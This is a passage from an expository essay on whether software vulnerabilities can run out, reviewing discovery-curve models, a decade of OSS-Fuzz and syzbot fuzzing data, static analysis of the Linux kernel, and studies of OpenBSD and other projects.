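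Both views fit the formula. Multiplying every *p* by ten has nearly the same effect as multiplying the effort by ten, which finds about 100 more bugs in the example as long as harder groups remain. A single improvement therefore produces a surge that fades, but a series of tenfold improvements could keep revealing bugs for years, even in code that nobody changes.

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, modelled speed and skill separately. The rate of discovery after *t* weeks is *C*/*t*^α, where *C* is roughly the initial rate and α measures how quickly discovery slows. The total found levels off if α is above 1 and grows without limit if α is below 1. From earlier studies they took α values of 2 to 4 for a simple fuzzer that ignores feedback, and about 0.4 for the crowd of outsiders who submit vulnerabilities to a bug bounty programme for payment. Böhme and Falk's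 straight line corresponds to α = 1, the border between the two cases.

With Lohn and Jackson's figures, the crowd finds about 100 vulnerabilities in the first year and about 420 in ten years. A machine with the crowd's skill and ten times its speed finds about 420 in the first year and about 1,700 in ten. A machine that works at the crowd's speed but has an α ten times smaller, which makes it much better at finding hard vulnerabilities, finds about 270 in the first year and about 2,500 in ten. Lohn and Jackson therefore favour speed for clearing a program before release, and warn that a more creative searcher could keep supplying attackers with vulnerabilities.

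A program that never changes can't yield vulnerabilities without limit, as Lohn and Jackson acknowledge, so an α below 1 can describe only part of its curve. The human figure may also understate how quickly a fixed pool of vulnerabilities runs out. Companies usually keep changing the products in their bounty programmes, so some later finds may be vulnerabilities that didn't exist when the search began.

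### Who stops first

As the curve flattens, defenders have to decide when to stop fuzzing. Microsoft Research's rule is to continue until the cost of finding and handling the next bug exceeds the cost of dealing with a publicly known vulnerability multiplied by the chance that outsiders would find or exploit it.

Suppose a unit of effort in the four-group example costs $10, and finding a bug first saves the defender $10,000. The defender should stop when the next bug would take 1,000 units to find. That point comes after about 35,000 units, with 327 bugs found and 73 left. Since the easy bugs are gone, an attacker would start where the defender stopped. If each bug earned the attacker $100,000, they could search profitably for another 195,000 units, spending about $2 million, and would expect to find 63 of the 73. By the earlier definition, the program is not exhausted, even though stopping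 made commercial sense for the defender. By the same reasoning, Microsoft Research expects state-sponsored groups, which don't need to make a profit, to search longer than software makers.

### Models with a total and models without

Engineers had been fitting curves to bug discoveries long before modern fuzzing, to predict how reliable a program would become as testers corrected it. They call the equations reliability-growth models. The Jelinski–Moranda model assumes that the program starts with *N* bugs, all equally likely to cause a failure, and that each repair is perfect. The Goel–Okumoto model has nearly the same curve but treats the number of failures as random, with an expected total of *N*. As *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) sets out, the expected number of failures by time *t* is

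*N*(1 − e^(−φ*t*))

where φ is the rate at which each remaining bug shows itself. This is the formula for *S*(*n*) with every *p* the same, and the curve levels off at *N*.

The Musa–Okumoto model has no such ceiling. Its expected number of failures is

*a* ln(1 + *bt*)

where ln is the natural logarithm, *a* sets the scale and *b* sets how early the curve bends. The failure rate falls exponentially with the number of failures so far, but it never reaches zero, and the total grows without limit as *t* does. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) describes the reasoning behind such models: nobody can reach fault-free software, because a repair can introduce new faults. In the terms used for the pool, that is inflow. But a long tail of ever harder bugs can produce the same curve without any inflow.

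In *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) tried to explain why large systems improve so slowly under testing. Edward Adams had found in IBM's mainframe operating systems that the chance of a failure on the *t*-th test fell roughly as *k*/*t*, for some constant *k*, rather than exponentially, as it would for a single bug. Brady and colleagues assumed a finite number of bugs, *N*₀, that vary in how often they cause failures. They showed that the failure rate multiplied by *t* can't exceed a fixed limit, and argued that in a large system this product stays nearly constant over a wide middle range of *t*. In that range, the number of bugs left is about *N*₀ − *k* ln *t*.

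The four-group example behaves this way too. Yield multiplied by effort is 47 after 1,000 units, 46 after 10,000 and 37 after 100,000, then drops almost to zero after a million, when the bugs run out. Throughout the middle range, yield follows a 1/*t* law that depends on *k*, and a tester cannot learn anything about *N*₀ from it.

Under the 1/*t* law, a program that should run for 10,000 hours between failures needs at least about 10,000 hours of testing. The law describes only the tests that people ran. Brady and colleagues report that when a team passes its tested software to another tester, the new tester often quickly finds important bugs, much as a new fuzzer does.

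Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, a report for NASA, showed that all these curves come from the same sum. If every bug has the same rate, the sum gives the Jelinski–Moranda curve, and other mixtures of rates give Musa–Okumoto and the rest. Miller also had some evidence about real mixtures, from experiments in which P. M. Nagel had two programs written to each specification and ran each program through debugging 50 times to measure how often each bug appeared. The rates were roughly geometric, with each bug a constant fraction as likely to appear as the one before it. Rates spread this way produce a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

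### Why early data fit both

Suppose the Goel–Okumoto model predicts that a program has 100 bugs in total, with φ = 0.01 a day. A Musa–Okumoto model with *a* = 100 and *b* = 0.01 starts at the same discovery rate and initially slows just as quickly, but its predicted total grows without limit.

| Day | Finite total of 100 | No final total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 39 | 41 |
| 100 | 63 | 69 |
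| 200 | 86 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 240 |

On day 50 the predictions differ by about one bug, while chance alone would typically move the count by about six. Even on day 100 the gap is smaller than the typical variation from chance. Fitting each model to the data would bring the two curves closer still.

Miller reached the same conclusion mathematically by placing the models in one family with a continuous shape parameter. The number of bugs is finite if the parameter is positive and infinite if it is zero (the Musa–Okumoto model) or negative. Data from a limited period show "no sharp demarcation" between finite and infinite models. If the true value is slightly above zero, the infinite model can fit the data better than the finite model that produced them.

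The shape of a fitted curve can also mislead. In *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, Huynh (2026) fitted a curve to 14 days of failure records from an IBM program. The curve only gets steeper within those 14 days, but when extended to day 21, it begins to level off halfway through day 15. The levelling-off comes from the equation Huynh chose, and the records don't show whether it would have happened. Huynh also tested a statistical procedure for inferring the true shape from failure records. In 200 simulated histories of one difficult type, it gave a single definite answer only 22 times, and 11 of those answers were wrong.

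In the table above, the gap becomes noticeable only around day 200, when the predictions are 86 and 110. If the finite model is right, testers will have found 86% of the bugs by then, so we can't tell from the curve that the pool is running out until most of it is gone.

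## What a decade of large-scale fuzzing shows

The formulas for a discovery curve assume that the program never changes and is always searched the same way. In real projects, both the code and the search methods change. The longest records of bug-finding under these conditions come from two Google services: OSS-Fuzz, which has fuzzed open-source projects since late 2016, and syzbot, which has fuzzed the Linux kernel since 2017.

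OSS-Fuzz found more than 1,000 bugs in 47 projects in its first five months (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017, *OSS-Fuzz*). By May 2025 it had helped developers find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in about 1,000 projects (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2025, *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation*). Syzbot has reported more than 13,500 bugs to the kernel's mailing lists (Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, 2025, *Syzbot BoF (2025)*) and now produces around 1,500 new findings a year (Nogikh, 2026, *Automating Kernel Bug Fixes*).

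Only about a fifth of the OSS-Fuzz total are vulnerabilities, and most studies of these services count all bugs together.

### How continuous fuzzing works

Fuzzing a project starts with a harness, a short program that takes bytes from the fuzzer and passes them to the code under test in a form the code accepts. A harness for an image library, for instance, passes the bytes as if they were an image file. The fuzzer can test only the code that a harness calls.

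OSS-Fuzz builds the current version of each project every day and runs its harnesses. The fuzzer saves the inputs that reach new code, so each day's search can build on inputs found on earlier days.

Many errors don't make a program crash. For example, a program that reads memory it has already released may keep running normally. The test version therefore contains sanitizers, extra checks that stop the program as soon as a certain kind of error occurs. One sanitizer detects reads and writes outside valid memory, and another detects the use of uninitialised memory.

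*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) describes how OSS-Fuzz handles a crash. The service checks whether the crash comes from a known bug, trims the input to a smaller one that still causes the crash, and replays it on older versions to find the range of changes in which the crash first appeared. It then files a report, which stays private for up to 90 days so that developers can fix the bug before attackers read about it. It keeps replaying the input on new versions and marks the bug as fixed when the crash stops.

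Syzbot works in much the same way, but its inputs are sequences of system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. It generates them from handwritten descriptions, which serve the same purpose as harnesses. If nobody has described a call, syzbot can't properly test the code behind it.

### The burst and what follows it

Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, examined about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 OSS-Fuzz projects with at least a year's worth of daily results. Fuzzing found a bug in 36% of the projects in the first session, 20% in the second and below 5% by the 26th. The share then stayed around 2.2%, drifting slightly downward, for more than two thousand sessions. At one session a day, that rate means fuzzing finds a bug in a project on about eight days a year.

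In *Regression Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Zhu and Böhme found the same pattern in about 23,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs. A new project usually produces two or three reports a day at first, then a constant three or four a week. Those rates are too high for a typical project. Ding and Le Goues counted 23,907 bugs in 316 projects over more than four years, an average of 76 each, and a project with three or four reports a week would reach that number in about five months. The rates presumably describe the projects with the most reports. The initial burst and later constant rate are therefore well established, but it is still unclear how high the constant rate is.

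Bug discovery is also less steady in individual projects than in the averages. Among projects with more than 200 bugs, Ding and Le Goues often found quiet periods interrupted by sudden bursts of discoveries. OSS-Fuzz amplifies this pattern by giving more machine time to harnesses that are reaching new code. A few quiet months are therefore weak evidence that a project has run out of bugs.

Bug reports decline after the first burst mostly because the old bugs run out. In *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023) fitted a trend line to the reports for each of 562 projects and found a decline in 94.6% of them. In systemd, which starts and manages services on many Linux systems, OSS-Fuzz found 58 bugs in 2018, 45 in 2019 and 21 in 2020. Keller and colleagues then removed the bugs that were already in the code when fuzzing began. Only 51.9% of the 536 projects that still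 had enough data showed a decline, about what one would expect if reports of newer bugs were as likely to rise as to fall. This comparison is limited because they could trace only 8,114 of the 44,102 reports to the change that introduced the bug.

### Where the later finds come from

A steady trickle of finds could come from new code, from old code that the fuzzer could not reach before, from better fuzzers and sanitizers, or from more time spent on the same code. New code adds bugs to the pool, whereas a better harness exposes old bugs that were already in it.

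New code seems to be the largest source of the bugs OSS-Fuzz finds, though estimates differ. In *Regression Greybox Fuzzing*, Zhu and Böhme classed 77% of the bugs as regressions, meaning that they could identify the change that introduced the bug. The share rose from 20% for a project's first bug to 92% after a few hundred reports. Keller and colleagues traced the history of the lines changed in each repair and found that 47% of the bugs were older than the project's use of fuzzing, which leaves 53% for later code.

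Part of the gap may come from the way researchers date a bug. Replaying a crash on old versions finds the change that made the bug appear, which may not be the change that caused it. *Syzbot 7 years of continuous kernel fuzzing* (2023), slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, describes this as an unsolved problem. If a faulty function sat unused for ten years until a programmer added a menu item that calls it last week, the replay would date the bug to last week, but the history of the faulty lines would date it to ten years ago. The choice of date also affects how quickly fuzzing seems to work. Ding and Le Goues, who used the replay dates, found a median of 5 days from introduction to detection. Keller and colleagues, who used the history of the lines, found a median of 324 days from introduction to repair.

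*SyzRetrospector*, by Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian, provides a more direct measurement for the kernel. They took 695 bugs that syzbot had found and developers had fixed. For each bug, they rebuilt syzbot's past test set-ups, using the kernel, fuzzer and call descriptions from a given day, and searched for the first day the fuzzer could have found it. They then recorded what had changed that day. They checked 50 results by hand, and 45 were right.

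| What made the bug findable | Share of the 695 bugs |
|---|---|
| Nothing, as syzbot could find it from the start | 31.5% |
| Another change to the kernel's code | 23.3% |
| A new or updated system-call description | 20.6% |
| The repair of a different bug that had blocked the way | 13.8% |
| Another change to the fuzzer | 10.5% |
| A new or improved sanitizer | 0.3% |

Syzbot therefore could not detect about two thirds of the bugs for some time. One fault in the kernel's USB code dated from February 2015, but it only made a request fail silently. In May 2021 a developer added a warning for that condition, and syzbot reported the bug two days later. Another bug had been in the nilfs file system since 2014. Syzbot found it in November 2020, 57 days after syzbot's developers added descriptions of the nilfs system calls. Both would appear on a discovery curve as new finds, although the bugs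 were years old.

The tiny figure for sanitizers is misleading. Sanitizers helped to find 42% of the bugs, but the main ones changed little during the years studied, so they rarely made new bugs findable. A new sanitizer can matter a lot. Bursey and colleagues examined eight bugs that syzbot found around the time the kernel gained a check for uninitialised memory, and attributed four of the discoveries to the new check.

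More fuzzing of the same code mainly sped up the discovery of bugs that would have been found anyway, much as Böhme and Falk's simulations predict. Once a bug was within reach, syzbot typically took about two weeks to find it. In an experiment with 39 bugs, doubling the number of virtual machines from 10 to 20 cut the time needed to find three quarters of them from 30 hours to 12. But the study probably understates what longer fuzzing can find, because it leaves out bugs that were hard to reproduce, which are the most likely to need a long search.

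Nobody has made such a breakdown for OSS-Fuzz, but Shirai and colleagues offer a clue. Coverage, the share of the code that the fuzzer reached, had changed in 80% of the sessions that found a bug and 39% of the others. Both rises and falls in coverage were associated with finds, and the falls probably come from large additions of code. Most finds therefore seem to follow a change in the code or in how much of it the fuzzer reaches.

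A growing share of the bugs that syzbot finds in the kernel is new. Of the 92 sampled bugs it found in 2021, 32 had entered the kernel that year. For 2023, the figure was 32 of 51. The number of reports did not drop. Bursey and colleagues conclude that syzbot is approaching a "local ideal", in which it finds the bugs within its reach soon after they appear. They add that work on the call descriptions has slowed since 2021, which probably leaves a large group of bugs that syzbot cannot find.

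### The backlog of kernel reports

These curves all show bugs found, but the pool of bugs shrinks only when someone fixes them. Bursey and colleagues count over 6,700 bugs that syzbot reported in its first seven years, of which developers patched nearly 5,500, leaving about 1,200 unpatched. The larger total of 13,500 presumably includes duplicates and reports that syzbot closed without a fix.

Some reports wait because maintainers don't think they matter. Tso (2026), a long-standing Linux file-system developer, writes in *Re: Policy regarding linux-next only changes* that many of the reported bugs require administrator rights or a maliciously corrupted disk image that someone mounts without checking. An attacker who already has administrator rights gains little from such a bug. A reply in the same thread quotes a maintainer who rejects zero syzbot reports as a goal and won't spend personal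 time on it. In another message, a developer who writes fixes for syzbot's bugs finds it annoying that maintainers don't answer. Syzbot's team now has AI draft fixes for people to review, which may help with the simpler cases.

A backlog also distorts the count of new finds. According to Google's documentation, syzbot merges all similar-looking crashes into a bug while that bug is open. If ten different bugs crash the same function in much the same way and the first report stays open, syzbot records one find, and the curve goes flat with all ten bugs still in the kernel. An open bug can also crash the kernel before the fuzzer reaches the code behind it, as happened with the 13.8% in the table. The same problem occurs in OSS-Fuzz, where Ding and Le Goues found that 11% of the bugs they could check blocked the fuzzer in this way. Developers took a median of 12 days to fix these bugs, compared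 with 4 days for other bugs.

The number of open reports is not a reliable measure of the pool either. Syzbot closes some reports as obsolete when the saved inputs stop triggering the bug, as the *syzkaller bugs* mailing list shows for May 2026. The bug may still be there and only be harder to trigger. The count can also include bugs that have been fixed, because syzbot keeps a report open until the fix has reached every version it tests. A developer complains in *Why is this Syzbot issue still marked as open* that a fix can be in the main kernel for almost three months while the report stays open.

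According to the reply in Tso's thread, syzbot's early goal was to cut the bugs in each kernel release from 20,000 to 200. Linux releases come out every nine or ten weeks, so 1,500 findings a year is about 270 per release. That figure counts only the bugs syzbot found, and nobody knows how many a release contains, so being near 200 doesn't show that the goal is close.

### What a fuzzer seldom notices

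A fuzzer reports a bug only if one of its inputs reaches the faulty code and the fault then causes an error that the fuzzer can detect. A missing permission check usually doesn't cause one. The program gives an unauthorised user someone else's record and exits normally, without triggering a sanitizer.

Keller and colleagues compared the kinds of crash that OSS-Fuzz reports with the kinds of vulnerability in the same projects' CVE records. The records included faults in access control, password and key handling, and cryptography, none of which matched any kind of crash. Of 18,794 fuzzing bugs in projects with usable CVE records, only 9.2% had the same type as one of the project's recorded vulnerabilities. This figure doesn't measure the share of vulnerabilities that fuzzing would miss.

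Bursey and colleagues examined 30 recent CVE records for the kernel and found that syzbot could not reach 13 of the vulnerabilities. One was a double free, in which the kernel releases the same piece of memory twice. Sanitizers catch this kind of error easily, but syzbot's description of the system call lacked one flag needed to reach the faulty module. So fuzzing can miss vulnerabilities even in the classes it handles best.

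Flaws that appear only in a complicated state are also hard to reach. WireGuard, the kernel's software for encrypted connections between computers, does little until a network exists, and random system calls almost never set one up. Syzbot found a WireGuard bug after its developers changed the fuzzer to set up three network devices in advance. Many drivers need real or simulated hardware. File formats with a checksum, a number computed from the rest of the file, cause similar trouble because almost any change makes the checksum wrong and the program rejects the file at once. Görz and colleagues point out that a good set of starting files could then produce 80% coverage on the dashboard while the fuzzer tests nothing new.

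### Old flaws behind flat curves

In late 2022, OSS-Fuzz could no longer build the encryption library OpenSSL for testing curl. Some of curl's harnesses still worked, so the build as a whole did not fail, and the fault lasted until early 2024. Görz and colleagues count about a year of ineffective fuzzing. Anyone tracking only the number of new reports could have concluded that curl had few bugs that year.

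Such failures are unusual. Görz and colleagues followed 9,609 versions of harnesses in 342 projects and found that, on average, coverage declined only slightly. After an initial burst of bugs, the harnesses kept finding more at a steady rate per line of changed code. But about 5% lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update. A project can also outgrow its harnesses. In the encryption library Mbed TLS, Shirai and colleagues found that the code kept growing while the number of lines the fuzzer ran stayed nearly constant.

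Görz and colleagues compared the week before and the week after thousands of harness updates and found that the number of bugs per changed line rose significantly, mostly for harnesses that had been finding almost nothing. The share of code covered barely changed, so a project that tracked only coverage would have had no warning of these bugs. In July 2025, 1,665 of 1,957 harnesses in 179 projects reached less than 30% of the code that the service's analysis classified as reachable.

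Writing harnesses takes skill and time, so in August 2023 Google began using language models to write them for OSS-Fuzz. According to The Hacker News (2024), the new harnesses covered over 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects. They led to 26 bugs, most of them reads outside valid memory, as SC Media reported. One was CVE-2024-9143, a write outside valid memory that had probably been in OpenSSL for two decades. Google said that the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it. The flaw scored only 4.3 out of 10 for severity, but OpenSSL is among the most closely examined libraries in the world. In 2026 the bug-hunting project behind FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* repaired some broken harnesses and found an older flaw in OpenSSL, a 25-year-old read outside valid memory in its code for DES, an obsolete cipher.

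The fuzzing record therefore supports the claim that bug discovery saturates, but only for a given harness and set of sanitizers. Hundreds of projects had a burst of bug discoveries followed by a decline, and the bugs found later were largely in new code or in old code that fuzzers had only just become able to reach. There is no comparable evidence that a whole program has run out of vulnerabilities, because every discovery curve omits bugs that the harnesses could not reach or the sanitizers could not detect.

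The AI-written harnesses also provide some evidence for the optimists. They found 26 bugs in 370,000 newly covered lines, or about one for every 14,000, so the untested parts of these projects were not full of bugs that a fuzzer could easily expose. Those lines may still contain bugs, though, because running a line does not prove it free of them, as Google warns. For example, a line that divides by a number from the input works for every value except zero, and a fuzzer can run it thousands of times without ever trying zero.

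## What static analysis and years of auditing did to old code

A static analyser doesn't run the program, so it can check code that a fuzzer rarely reaches, such as a driver for hardware that nobody has plugged in or an error handler that almost never runs. Researchers have applied much the same static checks to versions of the Linux kernel dating back to 1994. The best record of human auditing comes from the operating system OpenBSD. The old code in both systems improved slowly, but it still contained mistakes.

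### How a rule runs dry

When a kernel programmer requests memory, the allocation function normally returns an address. If no memory is free, it returns a null pointer, which points to nothing. Using a null pointer as a real address can crash the kernel, so the code must check the result first. A static analyser can enforce this rule by following every path from the request to the first use of the result and reporting any path that lacks a check. Simple pattern matching is enough to find other mistakes, such as reserving only enough space for a pointer instead of for the data it points to.

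A person then has to read the alarms, because the analyser can be wrong. One rule flags code that uses a pointer before checking whether it is null. The check may come too late, or the pointer may never be null, making the check unnecessary.

An analyser raises the same alarms every time it applies the same rule to the same code, whereas a fuzzer can keep finding new bugs for months. In *Faults in Linux*, Nicolas Palix and colleagues ran the same rules over successive kernels. One rule catches code that might pause while holding a lock, which can freeze the system. It raised 161 alarms in Linux 3.0, and 158 of them had already appeared in the previous version. The researchers had judged 121 of those to be real faults and 37 to be false alarms. The three new alarms were all real faults.

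The rule had therefore saturated, but the pool was no emptier, since the 121 known faults were still in the kernel.

New rules can find faults that old ones miss, as Palix and colleagues showed when they added rules for RCU, a newer locking mechanism that lets programs read data while another program is changing it. The new rules never found more than 13 faults in any version, perhaps because the developers who used RCU were fairly experienced.

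### The Linux kernel from 1994 to 2015

In 2001, Chou, Yang and colleagues published *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors*, which checked 21 versions of Linux against twelve rules and found about 1,000 bugs. They also counted every place where a programmer could have broken each rule. If ten pieces of code request memory and one fails to check the result, the error rate is 10%. They used these rates to compare old files with new ones and drivers with the rest of the kernel. Error rates in drivers were up to seven times higher than elsewhere.

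Palix and colleagues rebuilt most of these checks with a different tool and applied them to the versions released from late 2003, eventually as far as Linux 3.0 in July 2011. The two periods look very different:

| | 1994 to 2001 | 2003 to 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Linux versions | 1.0 to 2.4.1 | 2.6.0 to 3.0 |
| Growth in code | about 16-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Growth in faults found by the rules | more than 33-fold | 1.1-fold |
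| Faults per line | roughly doubled | fell by 57% |
| Average life of a fault | 1.8 years | 2.5 to 3 years |

Only some of the bugs these rules find are vulnerabilities. Chou and colleagues also warn that their set of bugs may not represent bugs in general.

In the second period, the number of faults hardly changed even though the kernel more than doubled in size. It fell by 18% over the first 24 releases, then rose again, and Linux 3.0 had 12.5% more faults than Linux 2.6.0. Faults per line fell a lot, to fewer than 90 per million lines in Linux 3.0, but an attacker looking for any one fault would have had about as many to choose from as before.

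Of the 3,146 different faults that Palix and colleagues identified, 751 were already present in Linux 2.6.0 and about 845 remained in Linux 3.0. Programmers therefore added about 2,400 faults in seven and a half years and removed about 2,300, so the total changed little. Linux behaved like the steady pool in the opening section's worked example.

New code often arrived with a cluster of faults that developers fixed over time. The file system btrfs joined the kernel in version 2.6.29 with 36 faults, and only 6 remained in Linux 3.0. After the kernel gained a new pair of locking functions, misuse of them caused 23 of the 25 locking faults that appeared in the next version. Chou and colleagues had found that the newest quarter of files had up to twice the error rate of the oldest quarter. In Linux 3.0 the youngest half of the files still had about twice the fault rate of the next quarter, but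 among older files the rate no longer fell steadily with age.

Half of these faults survived for about two years, even though tools that could find all of them had existed since 2001. How easy a fault was to find made little difference to how long it lasted. Developers were much quicker to fix faults likely to cause crashes or hangs in normal use, and quicker still if the repair was simple.

The amount of clean-up also depended on a few people. In two consecutive versions, a single developer wrote 140 of the 253 patches that mentioned an analyser called Sparse. Patches that mentioned Coverity, the commercial version of the tool Chou and colleagues had used, came mainly between 2006 and 2009, when the US Department of Homeland Security was paying for scans of open-source software. Chou and colleagues also saw the effect of sending kernel developers several hundred errors from version 2.3.99.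 By the next version they examined, 95 of the bugs in their study had gone, but only four disappeared in the version after that.

An article in the USENIX magazine ;login: (2018) extended two of the null-pointer checks to Linux 3.19, released in 2015. Both kinds of fault had declined, one of them almost to zero. There were still 208 cases of the other kind, code that tests a pointer after using it. Programmers had introduced 112 of these in version 3.0 or later. The other 96 were older and had survived for at least three and a half years in which free tools could have found them.

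Linux may not be typical. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* reports no general rise or fall in security bugs across successive versions of many projects, though individual projects often had a strong trend in one direction or the other.

### Seven and a half years of OpenBSD

OpenBSD is a good test of whether vulnerabilities can be exhausted, because its developers audited its security extensively before version 2.2 and fixed numerous vulnerabilities without announcing them. If careful human auditing can remove all the vulnerabilities from old code, it should have come close there.

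In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested whether OpenBSD became more secure with age. Starting from version 2.3, released in May 1998, they collected the vulnerabilities reported up to November 2005 on OpenBSD's security page and in four public databases. They read earlier versions of the source code to find when each vulnerability first appeared, and chose the earliest possible date if they were unsure.

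Ozment and Schechter found 140 vulnerabilities, 87 of which were already in version 2.3. They call these 87 foundational. These form a fixed pool, because code written after May 1998 could not add to it.

Reports of foundational vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The 95% confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, don't overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The fitted rate fell from one report about every three weeks to one about every six. Half of the 87 took more than 2.6 years to be found, and the median for all foundational vulnerabilities must be longer, since some were still undiscovered when the study ended.

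Ozment and Schechter estimate that people had found 67.6% of the foundational vulnerabilities by the end of the study period, which would leave about 42. This estimate deserves little weight because it comes from Musa's logarithmic model, which has no final total, so a percentage of "all" vulnerabilities has no natural meaning. The model is more useful for describing how slowly the discovery rate was falling. If the fitted curve continued, the rate would take roughly another 14 years to halve again.

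Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos accept the decline but argue that it doesn't show the number heading for zero, because new code keeps adding vulnerabilities. That is true of OpenBSD as a whole, but the fall from 58 to 28 counts only flaws that existed in 1998, so new code doesn't affect it. A better reason for doubt is that OpenBSD's old code still yielded 87 vulnerabilities after experts had audited the system, and about nine a year were still being reported when the study ended.

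Other search methods also found errors that the auditors had missed. Chou and colleagues ran four of their rules on OpenBSD 2.8, released about two and a half years after version 2.3. Its error rate was 1.2 to 6 times that of Linux on all four. AI systems have since found old flaws in OpenBSD too.

Ozment and Schechter name several weaknesses in their data. They couldn't measure how many people were searching, or how hard, so some of the decline could reflect waning interest. When an outside supplier repaired several secret flaws in one update, they had to count them as one vulnerability, which could make the decline look steeper than it was. But OpenBSD's developers also added protections that made many vulnerabilities harder to exploit, and a count of reports doesn't measure that improvement.

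Old code made up 61% of the last version and accounted for 62% of the reported vulnerabilities. A line of old OpenBSD code was therefore not obviously safer than a newer one, though people had had less time to find flaws in the newer lines. Vulnerabilities per million lines ranged from none to 33 across releases. The rate was highest in version 2.4, which introduced the encryption library OpenSSL and a program for exchanging encryption keys. People looking for vulnerabilities give such code extra attention.

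Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the work in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, which follows OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and Firefox from 2011 to 2020. They found that both became less vulnerable with time, but not that today's developers necessarily write more secure code. The Firefox result shows that such a decline can reveal little about how many vulnerabilities remain. Less than six years after the study's data ended, a single AI model found 271 in the browser.

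### Why Rescorla saw no decline

Rescorla had reached a more pessimistic result in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), where he asked whether finding and publishing vulnerabilities does any good. Publishing a vulnerability helps attackers because many users are slow to install the fix, so it does good only if criminals would soon have found the same flaw. As in the sparse-or-dense debate, the likelihood of that depends on how large the pool of vulnerabilities is.

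Rescorla took the data from ICAT, a US government database of vulnerabilities, and first looked at four products: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Each had between 39 and 111 vulnerabilities. A straight line fitted to the quarterly counts showed no significant downward trend for any of them. An exponential curve did no better, and for Windows NT the data were so irregular that the fitting procedure failed. Rescorla then grouped vulnerabilities by the year in which they first appeared in a product. Among the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

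Pooling all the vulnerabilities did give a downward curve, with a half-life of about two and a half years. Rescorla regarded this as a best case, because the pooled data exaggerate depletion. The records cover only 1997 to 2002, so they can't include a five-year-old vulnerability in a program released in 2000, even if many are found at that age later. Old vulnerabilities would therefore look rare even without depletion.

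The two studies' results differ partly because they followed different software for different lengths of time. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD because its developers cared about security, reasoning that if even OpenBSD showed no decline, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. The decline they found is much weaker evidence about Windows. FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat 7.0, two of Rescorla's four products, came out in 2000, and his copy of the database dates from May 2003, so it covers only about three years of each. Both studies used the Laplace test, a standard check for whether events are becoming less frequent. In OpenBSD it first showed evidence of a decline after four years, and the result became statistically significant after six. FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat 7.0 were too young to show a decline at that pace.

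Windows NT and Solaris had been on sale for about seven years, so being new doesn't explain their results. The same test did show a significant decline for every product at the end of its record, but Rescorla set these results aside because the records are least complete there.

Rescorla and the OpenBSD researchers also dated vulnerabilities differently. ICAT doesn't record when a flaw entered the code, so Rescorla used the release date of the earliest version listed as affected. If a flaw has existed since version 1 in 1996, but the person who finds it in 2002 tests only version 5, released in 2001, the six-year-old flaw looks one year old. Ozment and Schechter avoided this by reading the source code, which is possible for OpenBSD but not for an outsider studying Windows.

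Better dates alone, however, would probably not have produced a decline in Rescorla's data. Rescorla points out that errors that make old flaws look young favour the appearance of depletion, because they leave fewer flaws recorded as old. The errors could still have blurred a real trend, and each group had so few vulnerabilities that any trend was hard to detect.

The choice of model also matters. Rescorla fitted an exponential curve, in which the rate falls by the same fraction every year, and, for the pooled data, a Weibull curve, which can rise before it falls. Ozment and Schechter tried seven models and required each to both fit the past reports and predict the next one. Only Musa's logarithmic model passed. Its rate falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so it has no fixed half-life.

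The two studies' numbers are closer than their conclusions. Rescorla's best case, a half-life of two and a half years, would cut the rate of reports to an eighth over seven and a half years. In OpenBSD the rate fell only to about half, so Ozment and Schechter, though more optimistic, found slower depletion than that. They have the better evidence that depletion happens at all, at least in a fixed body of code whose owners care about security. Rescorla was right to doubt that it happened fast enough to notice in ordinary products.

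Neither study could separate a shrinking pool of vulnerabilities from a change in how hard people searched. OpenSSL shows how large the effect of searching can be. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that after the Heartbleed flaw became public in 2014, OpenSSL's developers tripled the number of changes they made each month and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016. The paper concludes that a low count may only mean that nobody is looking very hard. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Tomcat, a related server. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of vulnerability fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people writing them.

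### Are vulnerabilities being found sooner?

The age of vulnerabilities when someone fixes them partly avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend directly on how many vulnerabilities people find. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) measured it in 11 open-source projects and found that a vulnerability stayed in the code for about four years on average. The figure was about two years for the browser Chromium and about seven for OpenSSL, according to *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*, from the team's university, TU Darmstadt.

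The average age of the vulnerabilities that developers fixed each year rose over time, partly because the code itself was getting older. These projects were moving the wrong way by Stenberg's test, in which the age falls towards zero once tools catch nearly everything.

A rising average age can also be a sign of successful cleaning. Suppose a project fixes ten vulnerabilities a year, each about a year old. Then a new tool uncovers thirty more that are fifteen years old, and the developers fix those too. The average age of that year's fixes jumps from 1 to 11.5 years, even though the code now has thirty fewer old vulnerabilities. If the tool found all the old ones, the average drops back to one the following year. The surge of decade-old flaws that Lbath and colleagues observed in 2026 could therefore mean either that old flaws are running out or that plenty remain. Only data from later years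 can show which.

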